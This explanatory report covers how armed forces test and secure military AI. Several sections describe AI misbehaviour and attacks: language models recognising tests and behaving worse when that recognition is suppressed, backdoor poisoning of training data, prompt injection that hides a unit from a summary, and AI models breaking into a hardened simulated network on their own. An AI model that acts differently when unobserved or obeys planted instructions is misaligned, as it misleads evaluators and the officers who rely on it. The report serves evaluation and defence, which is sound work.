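Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An image classifier can't treat a test differently, but a language model can notice clues that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy scenario. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Newer models are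 probably better at this.

There is evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, its behaviour in safety tests became somewhat worse. The experiment was not military, but a military planning assistant might likewise be careful about civilian buildings in an exercise set in an invented country, and less careful with real reports from a real city. In that case, 299 successful exercises would not establish that it is reliable in the field.

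More trials of the same kind would not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Testers can build scenarios from real messages, including their misspellings and irrelevant detail, or run the model in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and makes recommendations but the staff decide without seeing them. Evaluators later compare the recommendations with the staff's decisions. Shadow mode gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test and prevents it from influencing the staff. It cannot show how the staff would have responded to bad advice, so a force still needs trials in which people see the output.

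### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the drone, the main claim might be that operators can safely use the classifier to search one region between April and October. That claim depends on smaller ones: that the classifier meets its error limits there, that operators catch most of its remaining errors, and that someone will notice if the drone leaves its operating envelope. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the developer has 5,000 test flights but no evidence that anyone would notice early snow, the assurance case makes that gap visible.

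Assurance cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards. It also found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, which turned their work into a paperwork exercise. A force can reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for reasons the claims might be false.

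An official then approves the system, rejects it or sets conditions. Approval is easier to justify when it covers a narrow use and expires. Davidovic and Regan recommend gradual fielding within clear limits. The drone might first map empty terrain, then flag vehicles for a human analyst, and only later support decisions about strikes. Each stage provides evidence about the next, but good mapping results are little help in predicting how officers will behave when a strike depends on how the drone labels a vehicle.

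### Monitoring and retesting

Monitoring should cover the inputs as well as the errors, because a change in the inputs can reveal distribution shift before anyone reports a mistake. For example, the force could compare each week's share of images that show snow with the share in the test set. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which labels were right.

Measuring errors is much harder once the system is in use. Analysts could check a random sample of 200 labels each week, and if they found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1.5 per cent. But they need to know what each vehicle was, and after a strike the wreck may lie behind enemy lines. The force is also more likely to investigate vehicles it attacked than ones the classifier did not flag, so it may never learn about the targets it missed.

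After every update, the force must decide how much to test again. If a supplier changes the model weekly and the force wants 299 fresh trials for each version, it needs more than 15,500 trials a year. Regression testing is more practical. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine every difference. Suppose the new version corrects 200 old errors in 10,000 images and makes 100 new ones. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the force should still reject it if 60 of the new errors are civilian buses labelled as military.

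None of this is possible if the supplier can change a model without telling the force, as a company that runs a language model on its own computers might. The June 2026 memorandum requires American agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. The administration was mainly concerned that a supplier might disable or restrict a system during a conflict, but the rule also helps testers know which version they are testing.

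### What national policies require

The United States has published the most detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* already required "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests. Under the current version, issued in January 2023, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. After a change, engineers must run regression tests to confirm that the change has not weakened important safety features. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

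It's difficult to tell how this approval process works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either none had qualified or some had received waivers, which the directive permits in cases of urgent military need. The department later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

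The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No new text appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered standard TEVV methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Britain's policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers decision-support systems and office software as well as weapons, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. It requires project teams to plan verification and validation throughout a system's life, gives named senior officers responsibility for AI, and requires higher-level approval for the riskiest projects. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, version 1.1 is dated 13 November 2024 and sets "appropriate human oversight"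 as the standard for people's role. The publication is internal policy, not law. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to invest in mandatory testing and to be more open about how its forces use AI.

In October 2024, India's armed forces published a framework for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy, with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It gives developers and evaluators common criteria, which should help a force that buys from many suppliers. The public announcement did not cover what happens to a system that fails to meet the criteria.

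Under NATO's 2021 principle on reliability, members should test AI for well-defined uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification. The alliance's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023, and the revised strategy of July 2024 put more weight on a shared testing network. Certification would be particularly useful to small members that cannot afford their own test ranges. But each certificate would have to state the conditions it covers, because a drone that a Dutch laboratory certified for flat farmland might perform differently in Norway's mountains.

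None of these policies sets a general pass mark such as 99 per cent. That is sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting supply requests could be disastrous for choosing targets, but it allows an official to comply with the policy and still accept weak evidence. The Chinese armed forces publish far less about their rules, but Chinese defence writers discuss the difficulties openly. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of their journal articles. Many of the writers worried that military AI was hard to explain and trust, and that the armed forces lacked good combat data and adequate ways to test it. Realistic data is especially scarce because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Articles that describe shortcomings may partly be appeals for funding, and they do not reveal how Chinese officers test a particular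 weapon, but they suggest that some specialists on both sides worry about the same failures.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office

A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Its independence matters because weapons programme managers have reasons to report success. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, arguing that some of its functions were redundant and not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the changes removed nearly 100 civilian posts.

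The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in June 2026 and found large cuts among the action officers who assess individual weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the remaining officers had more programmes to cover, sometimes outside their expertise, and that GAO warned troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Legis1 reports that the changes affected the oversight of 173 programmes.

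Oversight of fast-moving projects is even more limited. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes in a fast-track purchasing scheme, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand that work. The armed services still run their own tests, so the other programmes may still have been tested, and the audit covered weapons in general. But fewer independent officials can now notice when a service chooses easy test conditions.

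Supporters of faster purchasing have a reasonable complaint about the old testing arrangements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon needed to update its test policies and described its testing as reactive. Programmes discovered problems late, which contributed to delays. Testing machine-learning models earlier and more often would address this, but cutting testing staff does not, unless the services or better tools take over their work.

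The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about speed. It set up what Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) calls "pace-setting projects", and it aims to give staff the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. At ten trials a day, 30 days is just long enough to show 99 per cent reliability on one task in one set of conditions, provided nothing fails. That may be enough for a model that drafts memos, but for one that helps choose targets, it will be hard to meet both the June memorandum's testing requirement and the January strategy's 30-day deadline.

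*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, specify criteria for TEVV, and require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Much of the text came from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by two Democratic senators. The House version was less specific, and Liang considered the bill's prospects uncertain.

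An October 2026 GAO audit suggests that existing guidance is not enough. Officials told the auditors that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The surveyed projects included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds that the AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for carrying out the guidelines was unfinished. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, so these figures are less certain than the main finding.

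### Patriot, Lavender and recent strikes

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that a system can succeed at its main task and still kill people on its own side. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. An error rate of one in a million, too low for any realistic programme of live trials to measure, would produce two wrong engagements on average over two million such chances.

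The task force attributed the deaths to more than bad luck. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in training exercises. Patriot units were also poorly connected to other radars, and their software ran largely automatically because its designers expected heavy missile attacks. The task force recommended better identification, a shared picture of the airspace and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

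The first change came during the war. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before a missile could fire. Ten days later, officers tracking what looked like a missile ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once and destroyed the American F-18. The crew had added a human step without testing how it would interact with the software. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in 2017 that training still relied too much on routine drills. In 2026 Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire.

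The Israeli army reportedly used a much simpler test for Lavender, a system said to have listed suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in about 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its wide use. Abraham reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Israel denied the main allegations and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack.

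If the account is right, the sample of 300 people was large enough to give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The result also avoids the base-rate problem, because the sample came from people the system had already marked. But a 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors. A link to Hamas also does not make someone a lawful target, and one of Abraham's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers. The 90 per cent figure would apply only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Sources said that the army later lowered the threshold when it wanted more targets, which would have added less certain cases.

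Newer cases involve failures that a test of the model alone might miss. Cole and Wilkinson cite allegations that an American strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data, and that an algorithm identified the target and people failed to catch the mistake. A model can process an old record correctly and still recommend striking a school, so tests have to cover the age and source of the data. Cole and Wilkinson also write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the Russia-Ukraine war. The public does not know what tests Russia had run.

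### Reporting incidents inside a force

A force learns about rare failures mostly from reports by the people who use a system. Near misses are particularly valuable because they are more common than accidents. If operators stop a drone from marking a civilian bus as a target 50 times for every time they fail to, developers could find the fault long before anyone dies. If a report includes the same records that investigators need after a mistaken strike, engineers can reproduce the case and add it to the regression tests.

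People have to feel safe enough to report problems with an AI system. In military aviation, safety investigators can promise not to use a witness's statement for discipline, because a separate legal inquiry establishes responsibility. A reporting system for military AI could work the same way. It should not hide a possible war crime, however, so it needs a rule for when safety investigators must pass a case on.

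The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The army could then learn of a fault the navy had already seen, which matters when both use the same commercial model. The June memorandum defines AI incident response to include both malfunctions and attacks, which helps because an operator who sees strange behaviour often cannot tell which one caused it.

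Incident counts are easy to misread. If one drone has twenty reports and another has two, the first may have flown a hundred times as often, or its crews may have reported problems more honestly. An incident repository would therefore need to record hours of use and the number of outputs alongside the failures. It would also omit errors that nobody noticed, so a force still has to check a random sample of the outputs that seemed fine.

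## How are military AI systems protected against attack and tampering?

Armed forces protect AI systems by controlling who can change the data and software, making models harder to fool, and limiting what a fooled system can do. Controlling access is largely ordinary computer security. Misleading inputs are harder to defend against, and researchers have repeatedly broken the defences. There is almost no public evidence of how well any defence works in combat.

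Puscas sorts attacks on AI into the same three categories that security engineers use for any computer. Attacks on confidentiality steal information, attacks on integrity change what the system does, and attacks on availability stop it from working. The drone's vehicle classifier faces different attacks at each stage of its life cycle, and a language model faces one additional kind.

| Stage | Threat | Main defence |
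|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Poisoned training data | Data provenance |
| Building and updating | Tampered components | Signed components |
| Storing and deploying | Stolen model | Access control |
| Reading sensors | Inputs made to mislead | Training on hostile examples, cross-checks between sensors |
| Reading documents | Hostile text | Isolation |

Every stage also needs a safe fallback in case the defence fails.

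### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a model by adding or altering training examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Poisoning may create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, the drone's classifier might label any military truck with a certain roof marking as civilian. It could still score 97 per cent in testing, because none of the test images would show the marking.

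An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning very little of its training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviour.

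Spot checks are poor at finding a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Adding more clean data may not help either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, some poisoned data did little on its own but created a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data.

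The main defence is data provenance, a record of where each item of training data came from, who labelled it and who changed it. If a supplier is found to be compromised, engineers can remove its data and retrain the model.

Provenance records are less useful if the enemy tampers with the scene instead of the files. An enemy that knows an army trains its AI on drone footage from the front can park decoys where the drones will film them. The records would still correctly show that the army's own drones took the pictures. Battlefield data like Ukraine's is the most realistic training material, but it is also the easiest for an enemy to influence.

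### Tampered components and stolen models

Armed forces usually start with a commercial or public model and add software from many other suppliers. An attacker could alter the model or any of this software. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that could run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

A digital signature lets a computer check that a file is the one its publisher approved. If someone changes a single number in the drone's model after the publisher signs it, the check fails and the drone can reject the file. But the check can't detect tampering that happened before the file was signed. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted code into SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it. Around 18,000 customers then installed an update that contained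 the code and had a valid signature. Armed forces therefore also need to check how well their suppliers protect the computers they build software on.

A trained model is also a file that a thief can copy. Access control limits who can copy it, and encryption makes it harder to extract the model from a drone that crashes behind enemy lines. An enemy that steals the model can benefit from the work that went into it, and can also test misleading images on it repeatedly in private until one succeeds.

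### Inputs made to mislead a sensor

The aircraft patches described in the first section had worked only on digital photographs. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patches outdoors. A patch on a vehicle's roof cut the detector's score for the presence of a vehicle to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level.

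In digital tests, patches on the ground around the vehicle worked best, reducing the detector's score by about 86 per cent. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better because it stayed in view. The researchers expected simulated weather to make the patches more robust, but it did not reliably improve them. A force that tests its defences only on a computer could therefore prepare for the wrong attack. The trial used YOLOv3, a civilian detector now several years old, and the researchers had full access to it, which made the attack easier.

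Simple tricks have fooled a military system trained to detect people. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent days refining the system with a group of Marines, then challenged eight of them to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two of them somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree, which a human sentry would almost certainly have noticed.

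One defence is to make misleading images, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This usually makes the model harder to fool with similar images, but it often reduces accuracy on ordinary ones and may not protect against other kinds of attack. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they examined by tailoring an attack to each. A developer's own report that a defence works is therefore weak evidence until someone else has tried hard to break it.

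Cross-checks between sensors can reveal attacks that designers did not predict. A printed pattern that confuses a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal camera, which detects engine heat. However, a serious attacker will try to fool both. When bidders for a DARPA programme asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, the agency answered that testers must consider effects on several (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025).

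When the sensors disagree, the system needs a safe fallback. A drone, for example, could leave a vehicle unlabelled and pass the image to an operator. The right fallback depends on the weapon, since an air-defence battery that holds fire whenever identification is uncertain may let a missile through. An enemy can also trigger the fallback deliberately. If the drone flies home whenever a patch confuses its sensors, an enemy can use patches to protect a convoy even if the drone never mislabels a vehicle.

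### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing is a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. No small change to the original image can alter that label. The guarantee covers any change smaller than this radius:

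radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many votes can change. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the winner's position on the bell curve can fall by at most r/σ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most r/σ. The label is safe until the two positions meet:

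Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the radius. If σ is 0.5, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies are classified as "bus" and 10 per cent as "troop carrier", the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

That is a very small change. To measure the distance between two images, engineers square the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), add up the squares and take the square root. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread across the whole picture, but not a single fully changed pixel, let alone a patch on a roof.

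More noise can shrink the radius, because it also hides the vehicle. If doubling σ to 1 reduced the vote to 70 per cent against 30, the radius would fall to about 0.52. The method is also slow, because the system can only estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate its radius. On a standard set of photographs, 49 per cent of the labels were both correct and guaranteed against changes of up to 0.5.

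A guaranteed label can still be wrong. If the classifier confidently calls a bus a troop carrier, smoothing guarantees that this wrong label will stay the same when the image changes slightly. Smoothing also does not protect against poisoned models, repainted vehicles or inflatable tanks. A photograph of an inflatable tank records the scene accurately, and nobody has altered the image.

These omissions matter because an enemy in the field can change objects far more easily than pixels. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that object detectors tend to resist tiny pixel changes, which limits the practical value of such attacks. Patches and changes to a vehicle's whole appearance are the greater threat, although people can often spot patches. Smoothing is most useful where an attacker could tamper with the image itself, such as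 on a data link between the camera and the classifier.

### Hostile text fed to a language model

Language models, unlike image classifiers, receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they cannot reliably separate the two. An enemy could exploit this weakness by planting a sentence in a public document that instructs any AI reading it to leave a certain unit out of its summary. Engineers call this prompt injection. Signatures and access control do not stop it, because the model is genuine and the officer using it is authorised.

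Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but determined attackers have usually got around this training. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks had succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Newer models may resist better, but a force shouldn't rely on the model alone to reject malicious instructions.

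A force can instead limit the damage by isolating the model that reads outside documents, giving it no power to send messages, open other files or change a target list. An ordinary program with fixed rules then checks what the model passes on. If a sentence planted in a document misleads the model, the model can't leak secrets or add a target, but the officer gets a bad summary and so still needs a second source for anything important.

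Isolation also makes AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, less useful, because an agent that can't act can only read information. The US Army's Project Griffin faces this trade-off. It aims to build agents that watch the army's networks and act against intruders automatically. An army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned that if the agents are vulnerable, "that just made it worse".

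### What GARD and SABER have tested

DARPA's main early programme for defending AI against deception was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which wound down in 2024. DARPA officials worried, for example, that a sticker could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) called existing defences "brittle" because researchers had designed them to counter individual attacks and had not tested them rigorously.

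GARD's most lasting product may be its test tools. DARPA (2021) described a testbed called Armory that lets researchers run their defences against known attacks and vary the scenario to see whether the results hold. Armory uses a public software library that covers misleading inputs, poisoning and model theft. DARPA also passed defences to the Pentagon's AI office. An official called them state of the art but gave no figures for how much they helped a fielded system.

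DARPA's *SABER*, the web page of the successor programme, says that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most experiments took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The attacks could therefore be weaker in war than in published papers, but they could also be stronger, because an enemy can combine them with hacking and jamming.

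The SABER programme is building a red team to test how well military AI systems are protected against attack. A briefing by the programme's manager, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), identifies eight points where an enemy could interfere, from the scene in front of the camera to the deployed model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model. The team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle for nine months and then a drone for another nine.

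DARPA plans to score the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and T and C are both 0.5. An attack that slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour gives P = 0.5 and R = 2. A better attack that slows it to 4 kilometres an hour gives P = 0.2 and R = 2.5, an improvement of 25 per cent. DARPA wants the score to rise by 20 per cent by the third experiment in each series and by 40 per cent by the fourth.

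A rising score means the attackers have improved, which is useful only if someone then repairs the weaknesses they find. SABER also leaves out language models because it concentrates on systems that classify what their sensors detect. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract in February 2026, according to its notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). No results appear to be public. If the programme's 24 months began with that contract, the drone exercises would start in 2027.

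### How far AI attackers have come

Stealing a model or poisoning its data usually means breaking into a network first, and AI can now break into networks cheaply without human help. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

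The cyber range Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. A military supplier might keep its models on a similar network. The AI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. It designed experiments and built its own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could attempt to break into a hundred suppliers for about $17,000.

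The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and one standard Windows protection was disabled. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI points out that few organisations still run everything on their own premises, as the company in the test did. Armed forces often do so for classified work, so this caveat applies less to them. But an attacker on the internet can't directly reach a classified network that isn't connected to it.

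Attackers outside the laboratory are using AI too, though less inventively. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). All of them exploited known weaknesses. Fixing such weaknesses quickly and following good password practice would therefore stop many of these attacks, but may do less against a model that can find new weaknesses, like the one in Zero Energy.

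Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. But a senior NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender who lets an AI agent change settings on a live military network risks shutting down something soldiers need, which attackers don't have to worry about.

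### When the supplier is the suspected threat

A force also has to trust the company that makes its model, because the company could alter or withdraw it. The Pentagon applied this reasoning to an American company when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

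The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work when the operation begins, and that nobody outside the chain of command can change it. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company which states its limits before signing a contract is not sabotaging anything, and that the government can buy from someone else.

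Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

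The government's concern applies to any supplier that can change or switch off a model remotely, whatever its views on weapons, so excluding one supplier improves security less if its replacement has the same remote access. A force can reduce the risk by running a fixed, signed version on its own computers and testing every update before installing it. These steps would not remove a refusal that the company had trained into the model, but testers could look for refusals before a commander depended on the model. The June 2026 memorandum already requires that no company be able to make material changes without the government's approval.

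When a force uses a version that the company cannot update, the company can no longer repair a newly discovered weakness overnight. Forces that insist on control over updates therefore need their own staff to test and install repairs quickly.

### Can rivals take part in red-teaming?

Allies have good reasons to attack one another's systems in tests. If a Dutch drone passes targets to a Norwegian battery, Norway is exposed to any weakness in the drone. Some cooperation across borders is practical, since the UK institute, a government body, has tested an American company's models on a network that it built with another American company, SpecterOps. But those were commercial models, and a ministry would be more reluctant to hand over a weapon's software.

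Sharing the findings with a rival is risky because the rival can exploit them. If a report shows that a certain pattern hides trucks from a drone, the drone's owner can fix the flaw, but may need months to retrain the model and update every drone. In the meantime, an enemy with the report could paint the pattern on its trucks. A state would therefore offer a rival only systems it did not mind exposing, and the rival would learn little about the ones it feared. The OSCE's experience with cyber exercises suggests the same limit, since only like-minded states were open to letting others observe them.

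Rivals could still work together on a system that neither fields, such as a civilian drone with a public model. Their engineers could compare how they search for weaknesses and agree on what a competent test includes. GARD's public tools already make some of this possible without a treaty. Each side might then trust the other's competence more, but it would not know whether the other had tested its real weapons as carefully.

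Rival governments could cooperate best on preventing third parties from hijacking armed drones. Each has an interest in the other's drones being hard for a terrorist group to take over, because a hijacked drone could start a war that neither government wants. Governments have little reason to help a rival's drones detect camouflaged targets, since those targets could be their own forces. Talks about signed software updates, control links and safe fallbacks would therefore be easier to start than talks about image recognition, although a state that hopes to hijack its rival's drones in wartime would hesitate to discuss even those protections.

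## Can hotlines and incident agreements keep an AI accident from escalating?

Hotlines and incident agreements can probably keep many AI accidents from escalating if both governments want to avoid a fight and have settled the details beforehand. A hotline is usually too slow to affect a crew's first reaction, which depends on rules and signals the crew already knows. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said what counts as an incident or whether it covers weapons.

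### A collision with nobody on board

Suppose country A's self-steering patrol vessel hits a frigate from country B in disputed waters at 02:00 and injures three sailors. A second vessel of the same type is five nautical miles away and heading for the frigate at 30 knots, so it will arrive in ten minutes. The frigate's captain has to decide whether to sink it. Country A's headquarters has lost contact with the first vessel and does not know whether a software fault, a hacker or a local commander's order caused the collision.

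The table shows what four measures would tell B. The times are illustrative.

| Measure | When it helps | What B learns | What B still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification rule | Days before | A planned to run two self-steering vessels in this area | What the vessels' orders are |
| Visible marking | Seconds after the vessel comes into view | Nobody is aboard and software is steering | Whether someone ordered the collision |
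| Code of behaviour | Within minutes | Whether the second vessel responds as agreed | Why the first one did not |
| Channel | Half an hour to several hours later | A's explanation and what A will do next | Whether the explanation is true |

Suppose the code requires self-steering vessels to stop when a warship sends an agreed radio signal. The captain sends it at 02:02, when the second vessel is four miles away. If radar shows the vessel has stopped by 02:04, the captain has little reason to fire. If it keeps coming, the captain can sink it under a rule both navies accepted in advance, and A has less reason to treat the sinking as an attack.

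The channel becomes useful later that morning, when B's government is considering retaliation. A can report that it did not order the collision and has recalled its other vessels, and give their positions so that B can check the recall.

A collision over the Black Sea in March 2023 suggests that a call can help contain an incident without settling what happened. A Russian fighter struck a remotely piloted American MQ-9 drone, and the drone crashed. The two defence ministers spoke the next day. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched, and the United States published the drone's video the day after the call, but neither side escalated.

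### What the 1963 hotline did

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It carried typed text rather than speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Their memorandum specified the cable route and equipment, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader.

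The line was first used seriously during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet radar operators could have mistaken this for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the line to tell Premier Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. After an AI accident, a state would similarly need to send a prompt explanation of any movement that the other side can see but may misread.

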